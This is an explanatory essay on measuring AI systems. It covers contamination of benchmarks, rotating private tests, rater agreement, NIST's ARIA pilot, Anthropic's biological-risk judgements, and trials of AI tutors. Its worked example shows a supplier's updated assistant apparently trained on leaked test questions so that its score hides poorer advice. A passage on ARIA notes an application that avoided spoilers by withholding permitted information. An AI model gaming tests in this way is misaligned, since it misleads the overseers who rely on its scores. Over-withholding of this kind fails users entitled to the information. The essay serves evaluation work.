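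A benefits office might one day submit its questions to NIST, but in the early phases NIST is choosing datasets partly by how easily it can integrate them. Sequestering the test items also has a permanent drawback, because outsiders cannot read them and have to trust whoever holds them, and it does not prevent a developer from training on similar tasks.

Another defence is to use newly written prompts. Visitors to Chatbot Arena constantly supply them, which LMArena presents as a remedy for the contamination of fixed benchmarks. New prompts prevent a model from memorising an answer key, but the ArenaHard experiment suggests that a developer can still train toward the kind of prompt that visitors write.

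Software can also generate new items from templates. Roig built a business benchmark for the company Kamiwaza AI from 19 question templates, each filled in 30 times with random values, for 570 items per run. Some templates also randomise the files and databases the model works with. This takes much less work than writing 570 questions by hand, but Roig acknowledges that random changes can make a question much easier or harder. A model could also learn the structure of the 19 templates even if it never saw the same numbers twice.

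An institution can also make its choice of measures unpredictable. Manheim suggests choosing them at random or deciding on them only afterwards, so that people do not know which ones to target. Suppose the invented office has four measures and bases a supplier's bonus on two, drawn at the end of the year. Tuning the assistant to one measure costs the supplier £20,000 and raises the bonus by £30,000 if that measure counts. If the supplier knew in advance that the measure would count, it would make £10,000. With a one in two chance, it expects to lose £5,000. Better advice tends to improve all four measures, so it should raise the bonus whichever two the office draws.

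The draw also exposes an honest supplier to luck. A supplier may spend £20,000 on serving claimants with limited English, and the office may then not draw the measure that covers them. A cautious supplier will raise its price to cover this risk. The office always applies its minimum standards, because detecting harmful neglect should not depend on a draw.

Deciding on the measures afterwards gives suppliers even less to aim at, but it has bigger drawbacks. Suppliers cannot tell during the year what the office wants them to improve. Manheim notes that such methods raise obvious concerns about fairness, that too little transparency reduces trust, and that the law sometimes requires transparency. The office could also pick whichever measure favours the supplier it already prefers. It can prevent this by writing down the measures at the start and leaving them in a sealed envelope with an auditor,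 which keeps them secret from suppliers and stops the office from changing them later.

### The office's rotating test

For routine checks after the purchase, the office keeps the 400 questions from the retest private and replaces 100 of them each round, so every question lasts at most four rounds. Writing and checking a question costs £30 of expert time, so each round costs £3,000. Replacing all 400 would cost £12,000 and leave the office unable to tell whether a change in the score came from the assistant or from the questions.

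The office writes the questions from its own logs, one per case, and removes anything that could identify a claimant. It uses only conversations that staff handled, because the supplier can already read those its assistant handled. Even so, each test sends the questions to the supplier's computers. The contract forbids the supplier from keeping or training on them, but the office cannot check whether it complies.

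The office can check for gaming by comparing results on old and new questions. Before the second round, the supplier installs an updated version of B. The office also tests the original version, which it required the supplier to keep unchanged.

| Version of B (invented figures) | 300 old questions | 100 new questions | All 400 | Gap between old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 282 (94%) | 93 (93%) | 375 (93.8%) | 1 point |
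| Updated | 291 (97%) | 83 (83%) | 374 (93.5%) | 14 points |

The updated version's total is 374, the same as B's in the retest, so an office that looked only at the total would have noticed nothing. But the old questions, or close copies of them, have probably leaked into the updated version's training data. The gap between its scores on the old and new questions is 13 points larger than the original version's, with a margin of error of about 9.5 points. The original version did about as well on the new questions as on the old ones, so the new questions don't seem to be harder.

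The office now relies on the 100 new questions. The updated version scored 83% on these, which is below the 93% pass mark even with a margin of about 7 points. The office goes back to the original version, asks the supplier what data it used for the update, and spends £9,000 to replace the 300 old questions.

This check is much less sensitive for a good assistant. If an assistant's true accuracy is 94%, a leak can raise its score on the old questions by at most 6 points. The margin of error on the gap between 300 old and 100 new questions is 5.4 points, so the office would often miss such a leak. It is much more likely to detect a leak that hides poor advice, which is the kind of leak that harms claimants.

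### Secrecy and outside checks

Keeping test items private protects them from leaks, but it also means outsiders cannot tell whether a question is ambiguous or its official answer is wrong. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of the risks of private evaluation, counts any organisation that hides some or all of its testing process as a private evaluator.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues for openness. Its researchers built OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 test items. In their comparison, newer models scored markedly higher on MMLU-Pro than older models did on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, even though MMLU-Pro was designed to be harder. Readers can't tell from the total scores alone whether the models had improved, the questions were too easy or the answers had leaked.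 Results for each item would help to separate these explanations.

The researchers argue that the added risk of contamination from publishing test items is manageable and less serious than the risk of making decisions based on poorly validated scores. They suggest keeping shared records of how people have used each item and whether anyone has reported a leak.

Their argument is convincing for benchmarks whose questions are already public, since publishing each model's answers gives away little more. It is weaker for a private test like the office's, where publishing the live questions would destroy their main protection. A tester can also publish the results and hold back most of the questions. LMArena promised to release all the votes behind its public leaderboard from July 2025, and the models' identities, but only some of the prompts. Outsiders can then recalculate the ranking but cannot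 judge most of the questions.

The invented office waits until it retires 100 questions before publishing them, along with the marking guide and every assistant's answers. This gives suppliers realistic practice material, so a future assistant may do better on questions in the same style without getting better at unusual cases. The office accepts this risk because outsiders can find mistakes that its own experts have missed.

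After the first publication, a welfare charity finds that the marking guide is wrong for three of the 100 questions because a housing rule has changed. If the live questions have the same error rate, the guide is wrong for about 12 of the 400, and an assistant that applied the current rules perfectly would score 97%. The office asks two experts who did not write the questions to check all 400 against this year's rules before the next round.

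## Adding qualitative evidence to the numbers

The welfare charity found the mistakes in the invented benefits office's marking guide by reading it. Marking another thousand answers with the same guide would only have repeated the mistakes. Reading, watching and asking can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. But people read selectively, disagree about what they read and remember dramatic cases best, so qualitative evidence needs rules as much as a metric does.

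### What a score leaves out

| Kind of evidence | What it can reveal that a score cannot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Where a conversation went wrong, and why | Readers disagree, and a small sample misses rare faults |
| Expert red-teaming | Whether a determined person can make the system fail, and with how much effort | It gives no estimate of how often ordinary users meet the failure |
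| Interviews with users and staff | What people did after the conversation, and what they have stopped trying | People who gave up are hard to find |
| Incident narratives | The chain of events that turned an answer into a loss | Undramatic losses go unreported |
| Open-ended trials on real tasks | How the system sets priorities when nobody has spelled out the task | Each trial is expensive, so there are few |

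In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests leading AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. On a more open-ended research task, however, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. A fixed task could hardly have exposed this weakness, because its writer has already chosen the measure of success.

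Interviews can fill other gaps. For its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR used scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff. In its November 2026 summary on Mythos 5.2, METR judged the model to be a substantial step above the previous generation on verifiable tasks, based mainly on one task and on what Anthropic told it. METR discloses that it worked unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. Any institution that relies on interviews should also record who the interviewees work for.

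The invented office has started by sending a tenth of its claimants to system B, which passed the accuracy test with 93.5%. In interviews, frontline advisers report that some claimants phone to read out B's answers and ask whether they are true. The logs mark these claimants' conversations with B as closed. The office also writes up the case of a claimant who lost two weeks' housing support although B's advice was right. B told her to send a form, which required a document that her landlord refused to supply. She did not know that the office accepts a signed statement instead, and one more sentence in B's answer saying so would have prevented the loss.

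### Choosing what to read

One day an adviser forwards a transcript in which B congratulated a widower on his "change in circumstances", and by lunchtime everyone in the office has read it. The office should fix the wording. But the transcript is no evidence of how often B gets the tone wrong, because the adviser picked it for being dreadful. The office adopts four rules to stop such cases from standing in for typical ones:

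1. Draw a random sample before reading any complaints, and fix its size in advance.
2. Draw a separate sample from conversations where harm is most likely, and never add the two together to estimate a rate.
3. Report every incident with the number of conversations it came from, and explain how it reached the office.
4. Print a randomly chosen case beside any striking one.

B handled 1,600 conversations in its first month. The office draws 40 at random, then another 20 at random from those that claimants abandoned, concerned appeals, or came from claimants with limited English. Two caseworkers read all 60, and a third settles their disagreements. They find 5 transcripts in the first sample and 10 in the second where B failed to deal with something the claimant had raised. The first sample gives an estimated failure rate of 12.5% across all conversations, with a 95% confidence interval from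 5% to 26%. Pooling the two samples would have given a less reliable estimate of 25%.

Reading transcripts finds common faults quickly but usually misses rare ones. In a random sample of 40 transcripts, a fault that occurs in 5% of conversations has an 87% chance of appearing at least once, while a fault that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 has a 4% chance. The targeted sample helps find rare faults only if the office guesses correctly where they occur.

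### When two readers disagree

The two caseworkers worked separately, answering the same question about each transcript: did B deal with everything the claimant raised?

| Invented figures | Second caseworker: yes | Second caseworker: no |
|---|---|---|
| First caseworker: yes | 40 | 3 |
| First caseworker: no | 5 | 12 |

They agreed on 52 of 60 transcripts, or 87%, but some of that agreement is luck. The first caseworker answered "no" 17 times and the second 15 times. Two people answering at random at those rates would agree on (17 × 15 + 43 × 45) ÷ 60², or 61%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds this chance level, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance:

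kappa = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.867 − 0.608) ÷ (1 − 0.608) ≈ 0.66

Kappa fits this design because the same two people judged every transcript. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, recommends a more general statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, when some ratings are missing or the number of raters varies. For two raters with complete yes-or-no answers, the two statistics are nearly the same. Caban gives minimum values of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or fairness, and 0.80 for scores that decide on deployment or compliance. The last two are his own proposals. On a widely cited older scale, 0.66 counts as "substantial", but Caban objects that the scale was designed for behavioural science and has no special authority in AI evaluation.

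In Caban's survey of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Caban and three AI models each classified the papers, and they largely agreed on which ones reported such a statistic, with an alpha of 0.83. They agreed less on whether each paper's statistic suited its design. Depending on the rater, between 61% and 84% of the papers had an unsuitable, incomplete or missing one.

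Most of the caseworkers' eight disagreements are about whether giving a phone number counts as dealing with a problem. They rewrite the instruction and read 60 new transcripts from the same month, because they already know each other's answers on the first 60. This time they disagree on three, and kappa rises to 0.86. The margin of error is about 0.15, so the true kappa could still be below 0.80.

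High raw agreement is least informative about rare events. Suppose the two caseworkers each mark severe errors in three of 60 transcripts, with no overlap. They agree on 54 transcripts, or 90%, yet kappa is slightly below zero. The office therefore sends a transcript to a benefits lawyer if even one reader marks a severe error, and the lawyer checks it against the claimant's file.

Even readers who agree perfectly can be misled by the material they read. Caban cites an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues in which AI models played the customers of an AI agent. The agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer, and the simulation was less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. The same doubt applies to the invented office's retest of B, in which its own staff posed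 as claimants, but not to transcripts of real conversations.

### Checking an AI marker against people

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, and to look for bias in the grader. The office has already compared an AI marker with its experts on 400 answers. They agreed on 384 (96%), but a marker that approved every answer would have agreed with the experts on 376. The AI marker's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.68, well below Caban's 0.80 for deployment decisions. The office can therefore use the marker to choose which answers the experts read first, but not to approve an assistant. The network likewise considers automated evaluation particularly valuable for screening, alongside periodic human review.

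A representative sample has to include cases that may be hard for the marker, such as long answers and questions in limited English. It also has to include answers the marker approved, or the office would never learn which errors the marker misses. The people checking the sample must not see the marker's verdicts before judging the answers themselves, and the office has to repeat the check whenever the developer updates the marker.

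Judging the quality of an argument is harder than spotting a wrong benefit rule. Suppose the invented office asks its AI marker to choose the better argued of two draft letters refusing a benefit, in 100 pairs that a panel of experts has already judged. The marker matches the panel's choice 60% of the time, compared with 75% for a single expert from outside the panel and 50% for guessing. With only 100 pairs, the margin of error on the 60% is about ten points, so the marker's result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

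With chance agreement at 50%, the expert's 75% agreement with the panel corresponds to a corrected agreement of 0.5, so one expert's verdict on such a question would be fairly weak evidence. If three experts each matched the panel 75% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would match it 84% of the time. Experts trained in the same field seldom err independently, so the real gain would be smaller, but asking three is still better than asking only the most senior one.

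### ARIA and the return of the single score

NIST (2025) has tried to formally combine human judgements with test results in a pilot called ARIA 0.1 (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). Its report, AI 700-2, covers applications built for three harmless tasks, each standing in for a more serious risk.

| Task | What the application had to do | Risk it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without revealing the plot | Releasing private or dangerous information |
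| Meal Planner | Respect a person's diet and preferences | Faults in personalisation, such as harmful bias |
| Pathfinder | Give accurate travel advice | Stating falsehoods confidently |

An application broke its rules if it released forbidden information or withheld information it was allowed to give. NIST tested for both at three levels. In model testing, the application received a fixed set of prompts, such as a request for a 4 July barbecue menu for someone with coeliac disease. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it for their own ordinary purposes.

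NIST also asked the human testers about their experience. Red teamers reported how many attacks they tried, how many worked, how much effort this took and what strategy they used. They could also describe harms outside the task, which a fixed set of prompts would miss. Field testers rated the information and said, for example, whether they would cook the recommended meal.

Seven annotators then made 1,582 annotations across 508 dialogues. When asked whether an application had broken its rules, they answered "yes" 185 times and "no" 445 times, and could not tell 111 times, so 29% of the definite answers were "yes". A smaller set of labels that NIST calls calibrated had 49 "yes" and 218 "no" answers, or 18% "yes". Calibration usually means getting annotators to apply their instructions the same way, but some of the drop may come from a different mix of dialogues.

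NIST combined all this in a measurement tree, which groups data points into constructs and those into broader constructs, so a reader can trace a result back to its parts (*Branching Out*, 2025). ARIA's version is the Contextual Robustness Index, which runs up to 10. Higher scores mean more risk.

| Branch | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
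| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Combined score for validity and reliability | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns readers not to compare the columns, because each describes a different application and task. Within each column, the combined score is the worst of the three branch scores. This is safer than the usual composite score, in which good results can hide a serious weakness. Averaging the branches, for example, would have given the Meal Planner a 4.2.

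But a maximum discards information too. The Meal Planner's 6.30 comes entirely from the fixed prompts. If its field testing score had doubled to 5.60, the combined score would have stayed the same, even though field testing is the branch closest to ordinary use. A developer rewarded for lowering the combined score would therefore work on the fixed prompts, and NIST has published eight of those for this task. The highest of several noisy scores also tends to be too high, as the best of the ten suppliers' scores was.

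The TV Spoilers application shows a different way that a single score can lose information. Its score of 4.29 came from field testing, where users' ratings translated into risk scores of 5.00 for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, but zero for revealing spoilers. The application seems to have avoided spoilers by saying too little. It is reasonable to count that as a failure, since withholding permitted information breaks the rules, but someone who saw only the 4.29 could easily think that the application had revealed spoilers.

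The index brings back the problem of the single score if an institution publishes only the combined score or attaches a reward to it. The tree avoids this problem only for people who read the branches. NIST also matched the questions to the quality it wanted to measure after testing had finished, which leaves room for choices that favour a particular result. It plans to do the matching earlier, and is exploring weights and ways to carry uncertainty through the tree. Until those changes are in place, a buyer should set minimum scores for the branches and use the combined score only to decide where to look first.

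### Three uses for what people find

An institution can use qualitative evidence to find out what to measure, instead of making it part of a score. Each of the invented office's 400 test questions contains all the relevant facts in a single message. In the transcripts, claimants often add a fact later, such as a partner moving in, and B keeps answering the original question. The office now writes 50 test conversations in which the claimant gives the decisive fact in the third message.

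Reading the transcripts can also explain a score the office already has. B correctly answered 252 of 290 questions phrased in the wording of claimants with limited English. An expert reads the 38 wrong answers and finds that in 22 of them B took "my money stopped" to mean that a benefit had ended, when the claimant meant that one payment was late. With only the score, the supplier might have spent months improving B's general grasp of language instead of making the much smaller repair of correcting how B interprets that phrase.

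The strongest use of qualitative evidence is to let a finding block a decision. The institution needs to set written limits on this power before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a committee that likes the score can acknowledge the findings and proceed anyway, while one that dislikes the supplier can treat any awkward transcript as a reason to refuse.

### How Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.2

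Anthropic's recent decision about the biological risk of Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, rested heavily on expert opinion. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, CB-1 for weapons that already exist and CB-2 for novel ones, as its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 explains. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on LessWrong, describes CB-2 as the point at which a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need.

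In November 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the evidence from the model's system card. Participants worked with the model on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and graders assessed their reports.

Some results suggest the model helped a great deal. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the reports produced with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The system card also describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment," in which the model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overrated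 the novelty of small variations on existing work.

Anthropic had reasoned similarly in September, when it found that Opus 5.5 still had several weaknesses that it had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1. The argument is sensible, because a team that needs a model to replace a scarce expert needs the expert's judgement as well as speed. Mowshowitz and the LessWrong review both have doubts about the method, but Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below the threshold, and the review reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1.

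Mowshowitz complains that such assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes" and asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He also doubts that the method would predict a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an update to the threshold among the changes to the company's safety policy, so anyone comparing decisions from before and after August has to check which wording applied.

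The exercise could have missed some of the model's ability, because teams reported significant problems with the software around the model and might have done more with better tools. But the 15-day figure and the participants' statements are estimates of what would have happened without the model, and people can overrate a tool they have just used. A comparison with teams that worked without the model would test those estimates.

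The number and independence of the judges matter too. The LessWrong review found that Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.1 may have depended on fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons. It also criticised Anthropic for disclosing no outside check of these risks, although it had given outside organisations access to assess other risks. METR's work on Mythos 5.2, for instance, concerned AI research rather than biology.

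Another LessWrong post, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, proposes that developers add warning levels below the main threshold. Each would depend on something a developer can record, such as completion times in trials or how much human correction the model needed. For example, a warning level set at ten working days saved would have separated Mythos 5.2 from Opus 5.5. A fixed number also gives the developer a reason to prefer low estimates, so an outside body should choose the graders.

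Although the model stayed below CB-2, Anthropic still released it with protections. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public version, Fable 5.2, has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical research organisations must apply for access to Mythos. These measures reduce the harm a mistaken judgement could cause, if the safeguards hold.

### The office's blocking rule

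Before the two caseworkers opened the first transcript, the invented office had signed a rule for deciding whether B could serve all claimants:

1. The extension stops if the benefits lawyer confirms one severe error.
2. It also stops if the same harmful fault appears in three or more of the 40 random transcripts and a third caseworker confirms it.
3. Problems of tone and single complaints go to the supplier for correction but do not stop the extension.
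4. The head of service can lift a block only after a repair, and only if fewer than three of 40 new random transcripts contain the fault.

The office checked how often the second condition would be wrong. A fault that affects 1% of conversations would trigger it less than 1% of the time, and a fault that affects 10% would trigger it 78% of the time. But a fault that affects 5% would go undetected about two times in three. A limit of two transcripts would detect more of these faults but would also stop the extension more often for minor faults. The committee kept the limit at three because it was also following up claimants' outcomes.

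In 5 of the 40 random transcripts, B ignored something the claimant raised, so the extension stops. The supplier objects that B has passed every test. The head of service replies that the supplier accepted the rule when it signed the contract, and that none of those tests included a claimant who remembered something halfway through.

The supplier changes B so that it restates the claimant's situation before answering. The fault appears once in 40 new random transcripts, and the head of service lifts the block. One case in 40 is still compatible with a true rate as high as 13%, so the office adds its 50 test conversations to every later round.

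## Checking the metric against results after deployment

System B now handles all of the invented benefits office's 200,000 conversations a year, with staff taking over where necessary. Its average score on the office's private test rises from 94% in the first six months to 97% in the next six. Over the same period, upheld complaints rise from 2.0 to 2.6 per thousand conversations. The head of service has to work out whether B is getting better or worse.

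The office checked expert marks against claimants' outcomes before adopting them, but only for one month, with a different assistant and no contract at stake. To find out whether the score still tracks the goal, it has to repeat the comparison for as long as it uses the score:

1. Choose an outcome that neither the supplier nor the people who mark the test record.
2. Count every case, or draw a random sample on a fixed schedule.
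3. Compare the change in the outcome with the change in the score over the same period.
4. Write down beforehand how large a gap leads to a review.

### Choosing an outcome

Data on outcomes have to come from a source separate from the metric, because repeating a faulty measurement repeats its error. Gasser and colleagues, in Issues in Science and Technology, give the example of the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 1990 with a main mirror that was the wrong shape by just over two microns, about a fiftieth of the width of a human hair. Engineers had tested the mirror before launch, but their instruments were badly calibrated, and nobody made an effective independent check.

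The invented office counts upheld complaints. A separate unit decides which complaints to uphold, so the count doesn't depend on the experts who mark B's answers. Claimants who give up seldom complain, so a caseworker also follows up 100 randomly chosen conversations a month to see whether each claimant's problem was solved, as in the original trial.

The office assigns each complaint to the month of the conversation that caused it. Complaints can take eight weeks to decide, so the office waits that long after a period ends before counting them. Otherwise the latest months would always look better than they were. The office also records any change to the complaints procedure, since a simpler form could raise the count without B getting worse.

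### How long to wait before judging

B handles about 16,700 conversations a month, from which the office would uphold about 33 complaints at the old rate and about 43 at the new rate. When two periods contain the same number of conversations, the standard error of the difference between their complaint counts is roughly the square root of the sum of the counts.

| Length of each period (invented figures) | Complaints before | Complaints after | Difference | Margin of error |
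|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 33 | 43 | +10 | 17 |
| Six months | 200 | 260 | +60 | 42 |

The monthly figures are compatible with anything from a fall of 7 complaints to a rise of 27, so they don't show whether B's service has changed. The six-month figures do show a change, because chance alone would rarely produce a difference of 60. This assumes that complaints are independent. If one wrong form letter had produced 40 of them, the margin of error would be too narrow, so the office checks for common causes.

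Before B went into full service, the office decided to hold a review if upheld complaints over six months were at least 40 higher than in the previous six while the score stayed level or rose. If nothing had changed, this rule would trigger a review about 2% of the time. A true rise from 2.0 to 2.6 per thousand would trigger one 83% of the time. A monthly rule with a similar false alarm rate would require 16 extra complaints and catch the same rise only about a quarter of the time.

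Six months is too long to wait if something goes badly wrong, so 55 or more upheld complaints in a single month also trigger a review. That would happen less than once in 1,000 months at the old complaint rate, but in more than 90% of months if the rate doubled.

In follow-ups, the caseworker finds that 474 of 600 claimants (79%) had their problem solved in the first six months and 438 of 600 (73%) in the next six, a drop of 6 points with a margin of error of about 5. Fewer claimants had their problem solved and more complained, while the score rose. The 60 extra complaints trigger a review.

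### Six kinds of monitoring

The office's checks cover only part of what an institution could monitor. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) drew on three workshops and 87 papers to sort monitoring into six kinds. This is the March 2026 report in which NIST described monitoring after release as underdeveloped.

| Kind of monitoring | Question | Example from the invented office |
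|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | B's score on the private test |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Share of answers that arrive within ten seconds |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its quality high? | Interviews with claimants and frontline advisers |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Attempts to obtain another claimant's details |
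| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Checks that only staff refuse benefits |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people to flourish? | Whether eligible people receive the right payment |

The office's goal belongs in the last row, where practitioners have the least to work with. Rao and colleagues identify a lack of metrics for benefits to people. They also note that a harm spread across thousands of people may be impossible to see in any individual case.

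Many of the obstacles to checking a score involve getting the necessary information. Nobody marks live conversations right or wrong, and reliable judgments often come late, cost too much or never come. One workshop participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Logs may contain private information that the institution cannot share. Suppliers also release new versions quickly, so a new version may replace the old one before a buyer finishes checking it.

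Other obstacles come from organisations. Monitoring costs money, qualified staff are scarce, and companies have little incentive to report incidents. Participants mentioned Goodhart's law and the streetlight effect, which is the habit of looking where data is easy to get. The office avoided the streetlight effect when it rejected the closure rate.

Participants also wanted "deviation thresholds", departures from a baseline that would trigger a correction or review. The office's limit of 40 extra complaints is an example. NIST AI 800-4 contains no method for setting such a threshold and leaves open how often to monitor. If an institution can count the outcome, it can largely work out how often to monitor from how rare the outcome is, because rarer outcomes need longer monitoring periods. NIST AI 800-4 mainly records what practitioners find difficult, so it is more useful for identifying problems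 to plan for than for estimating how common each one is.

In August 2026 NIST published a draft that comes closer to a procedure. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), numbered AI 200-2, takes its name from test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation puts a system through a set of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages, which the office's work happens to follow:

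| Stage | What the invented office did |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organise | Wrote its goal on one page |
| Define and construct | Chose expert marks, upheld complaints and follow-ups |
| Apply and measure | Collected all three for a year |
| Synthesise and interrogate | Now has to ask why they disagree |

The last stage is the most useful addition, because a list of metrics is no guide to what to do when two of them conflict. According to Marks, an adviser on governance and risk, the draft also warns about Goodhart's law and recommends several complementary methods, including tests in real conditions. It has no standard set of tests that every system must pass, so an institution still has to choose its own outcomes and limits. Marks expects organisations to come under pressure to turn the framework into another checklist. His concern is reasonable, since a completed form is easier to audit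 than a good explanation. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October.

### Trials with AI tutors

Monitoring can show that a score and an outcome have diverged, but not what would have happened without the AI system. A randomised trial can show the latter, because it decides at random who uses the system. Schools are a good place to check whether scores match results, since researchers can record how pupils use an AI tutor and how they later do in an exam without it.

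Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in 48 mathematics classrooms at 12 schools in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students. For eight weeks, half of the classrooms used Gemini's tutoring feature in half of their weekly lessons, while the others had standard lessons. Students in the Gemini classrooms did 0.26 standard deviations better, enough to lift a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. According to the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of trials, the balanced panel contained 1,423 students, about a fifth fewer than had enrolled.

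Google had an interest in a good result, but an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the exams. The trial tested the model as part of a teaching method in which teachers prepared the lessons and students worked in pairs, so the gain cannot be attributed to the model alone.

The tutor's usage records looked excellent, with on-topic conversations making up 97.4% of messages and only 2.1% of Gemini's messages giving a direct solution. Yet students who started with stronger skills gained more, and the estimates imply a benefit of only about 0.06 standard deviations for a student one standard deviation below average. A school that judged the tutor by those two percentages would not have learned how little it helped weaker students.

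In Tennessee, the gap between access and use was much wider. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools. The researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school to use Khan Academy, a mathematics practice website, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Students in those grades gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year.

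In the trial, 96% of students messaged the AI tutor Khanmigo at least once. But the median student sent no messages on two thirds of their practice days, and messaged the tutor in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of all messages, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Someone who reported only the 96% figure could have credited the gains to AI tutoring, even though the gains were similar to those from Khan Academy without AI. The trial cannot isolate the tutor's contribution, because many control classes also used practice software.

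Oreopoulos and Low also kept in their sample every student who had ever entered the remedial lessons. Students left the lessons once their results improved, so following only those who remained would have excluded many of the students the programme had helped most. This mistake is easy to make in monitoring. The benefits office likewise draws its follow-ups from all conversations, including those of claimants who never came back.

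Other trials had better results, though much depended on how people used the AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) found that instructor-designed tools improved learning. A review, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), describes a trial with 95 construction engineering undergraduates. Compared with students who had only lecture slides, those who used an AI assistant with a structured prompting guide scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on a later test without AI. Those who used an assistant without the guide scored only 0.09 higher. A benchmark score for the assistant could not have predicted this difference.

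Students who do better during practice can do worse later. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams without it. A version restricted to tutoring avoided this harm. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found that mastery-based practice helped more students get three answers in a row right, but did not by itself improve how much they remembered later.

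One way to narrow the gap is to have the benchmark measure the outcome itself. *StudentBench* (2026) compares 13 AI tutors by how much students improve on material from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. This requires many students. The comparison between tutors was inconclusive among the 285 students who started with the highest quantitative scores.

### Trials in a laboratory and with programmers

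Language models do well on biology benchmarks, which raises the concern that they could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Participants had eight weeks to complete a series of tasks that model the construction of a virus (Active Site, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*). Half could use only the internet, and half could also use leading AI models of mid-2025.

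In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference is not statistically significant, and with so few successes, the trial could not rule out that AI nearly doubled the completion rate. The AI group did better on 16 of 17 narrower comparisons. The trial therefore shows that a strong benchmark score did not turn into a large advantage for novices in a laboratory, but the models may still have given some help, and later models may too. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft guidance for measuring such help.

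METR's 2025 trial with experienced programmers shows why an institution should not rely on users' impressions. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%.

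In a follow-up published in February 2026, METR estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI, although the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they held back tasks they might have had to do without it. METR therefore treated the estimate as weak evidence and thought the real saving was probably larger. Citing the earlier 19% slowdown as a description of current tools would mislead readers.

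### Trials age quickly

The same caution applies to the other trials. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro six weeks into the Sierra Leone trial, so the result reflects both models. In the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy set Khanmigo to open automatically in January 2026, but this did not detectably change how often students wrote to it. Khan Academy redesigned it more thoroughly after the trial. The biology results came out about half a year after the experiment ended.

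Shorter trials give results sooner. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes three four-week trials that teachers ran in English secondary schools. A web platform randomly assigned pupils to an AI tutor or a control group and analysed the results automatically, so the teachers needed little statistical training. Four weeks is long enough to see whether revision improves a test score, but not whether pupils still remember the material a year later.

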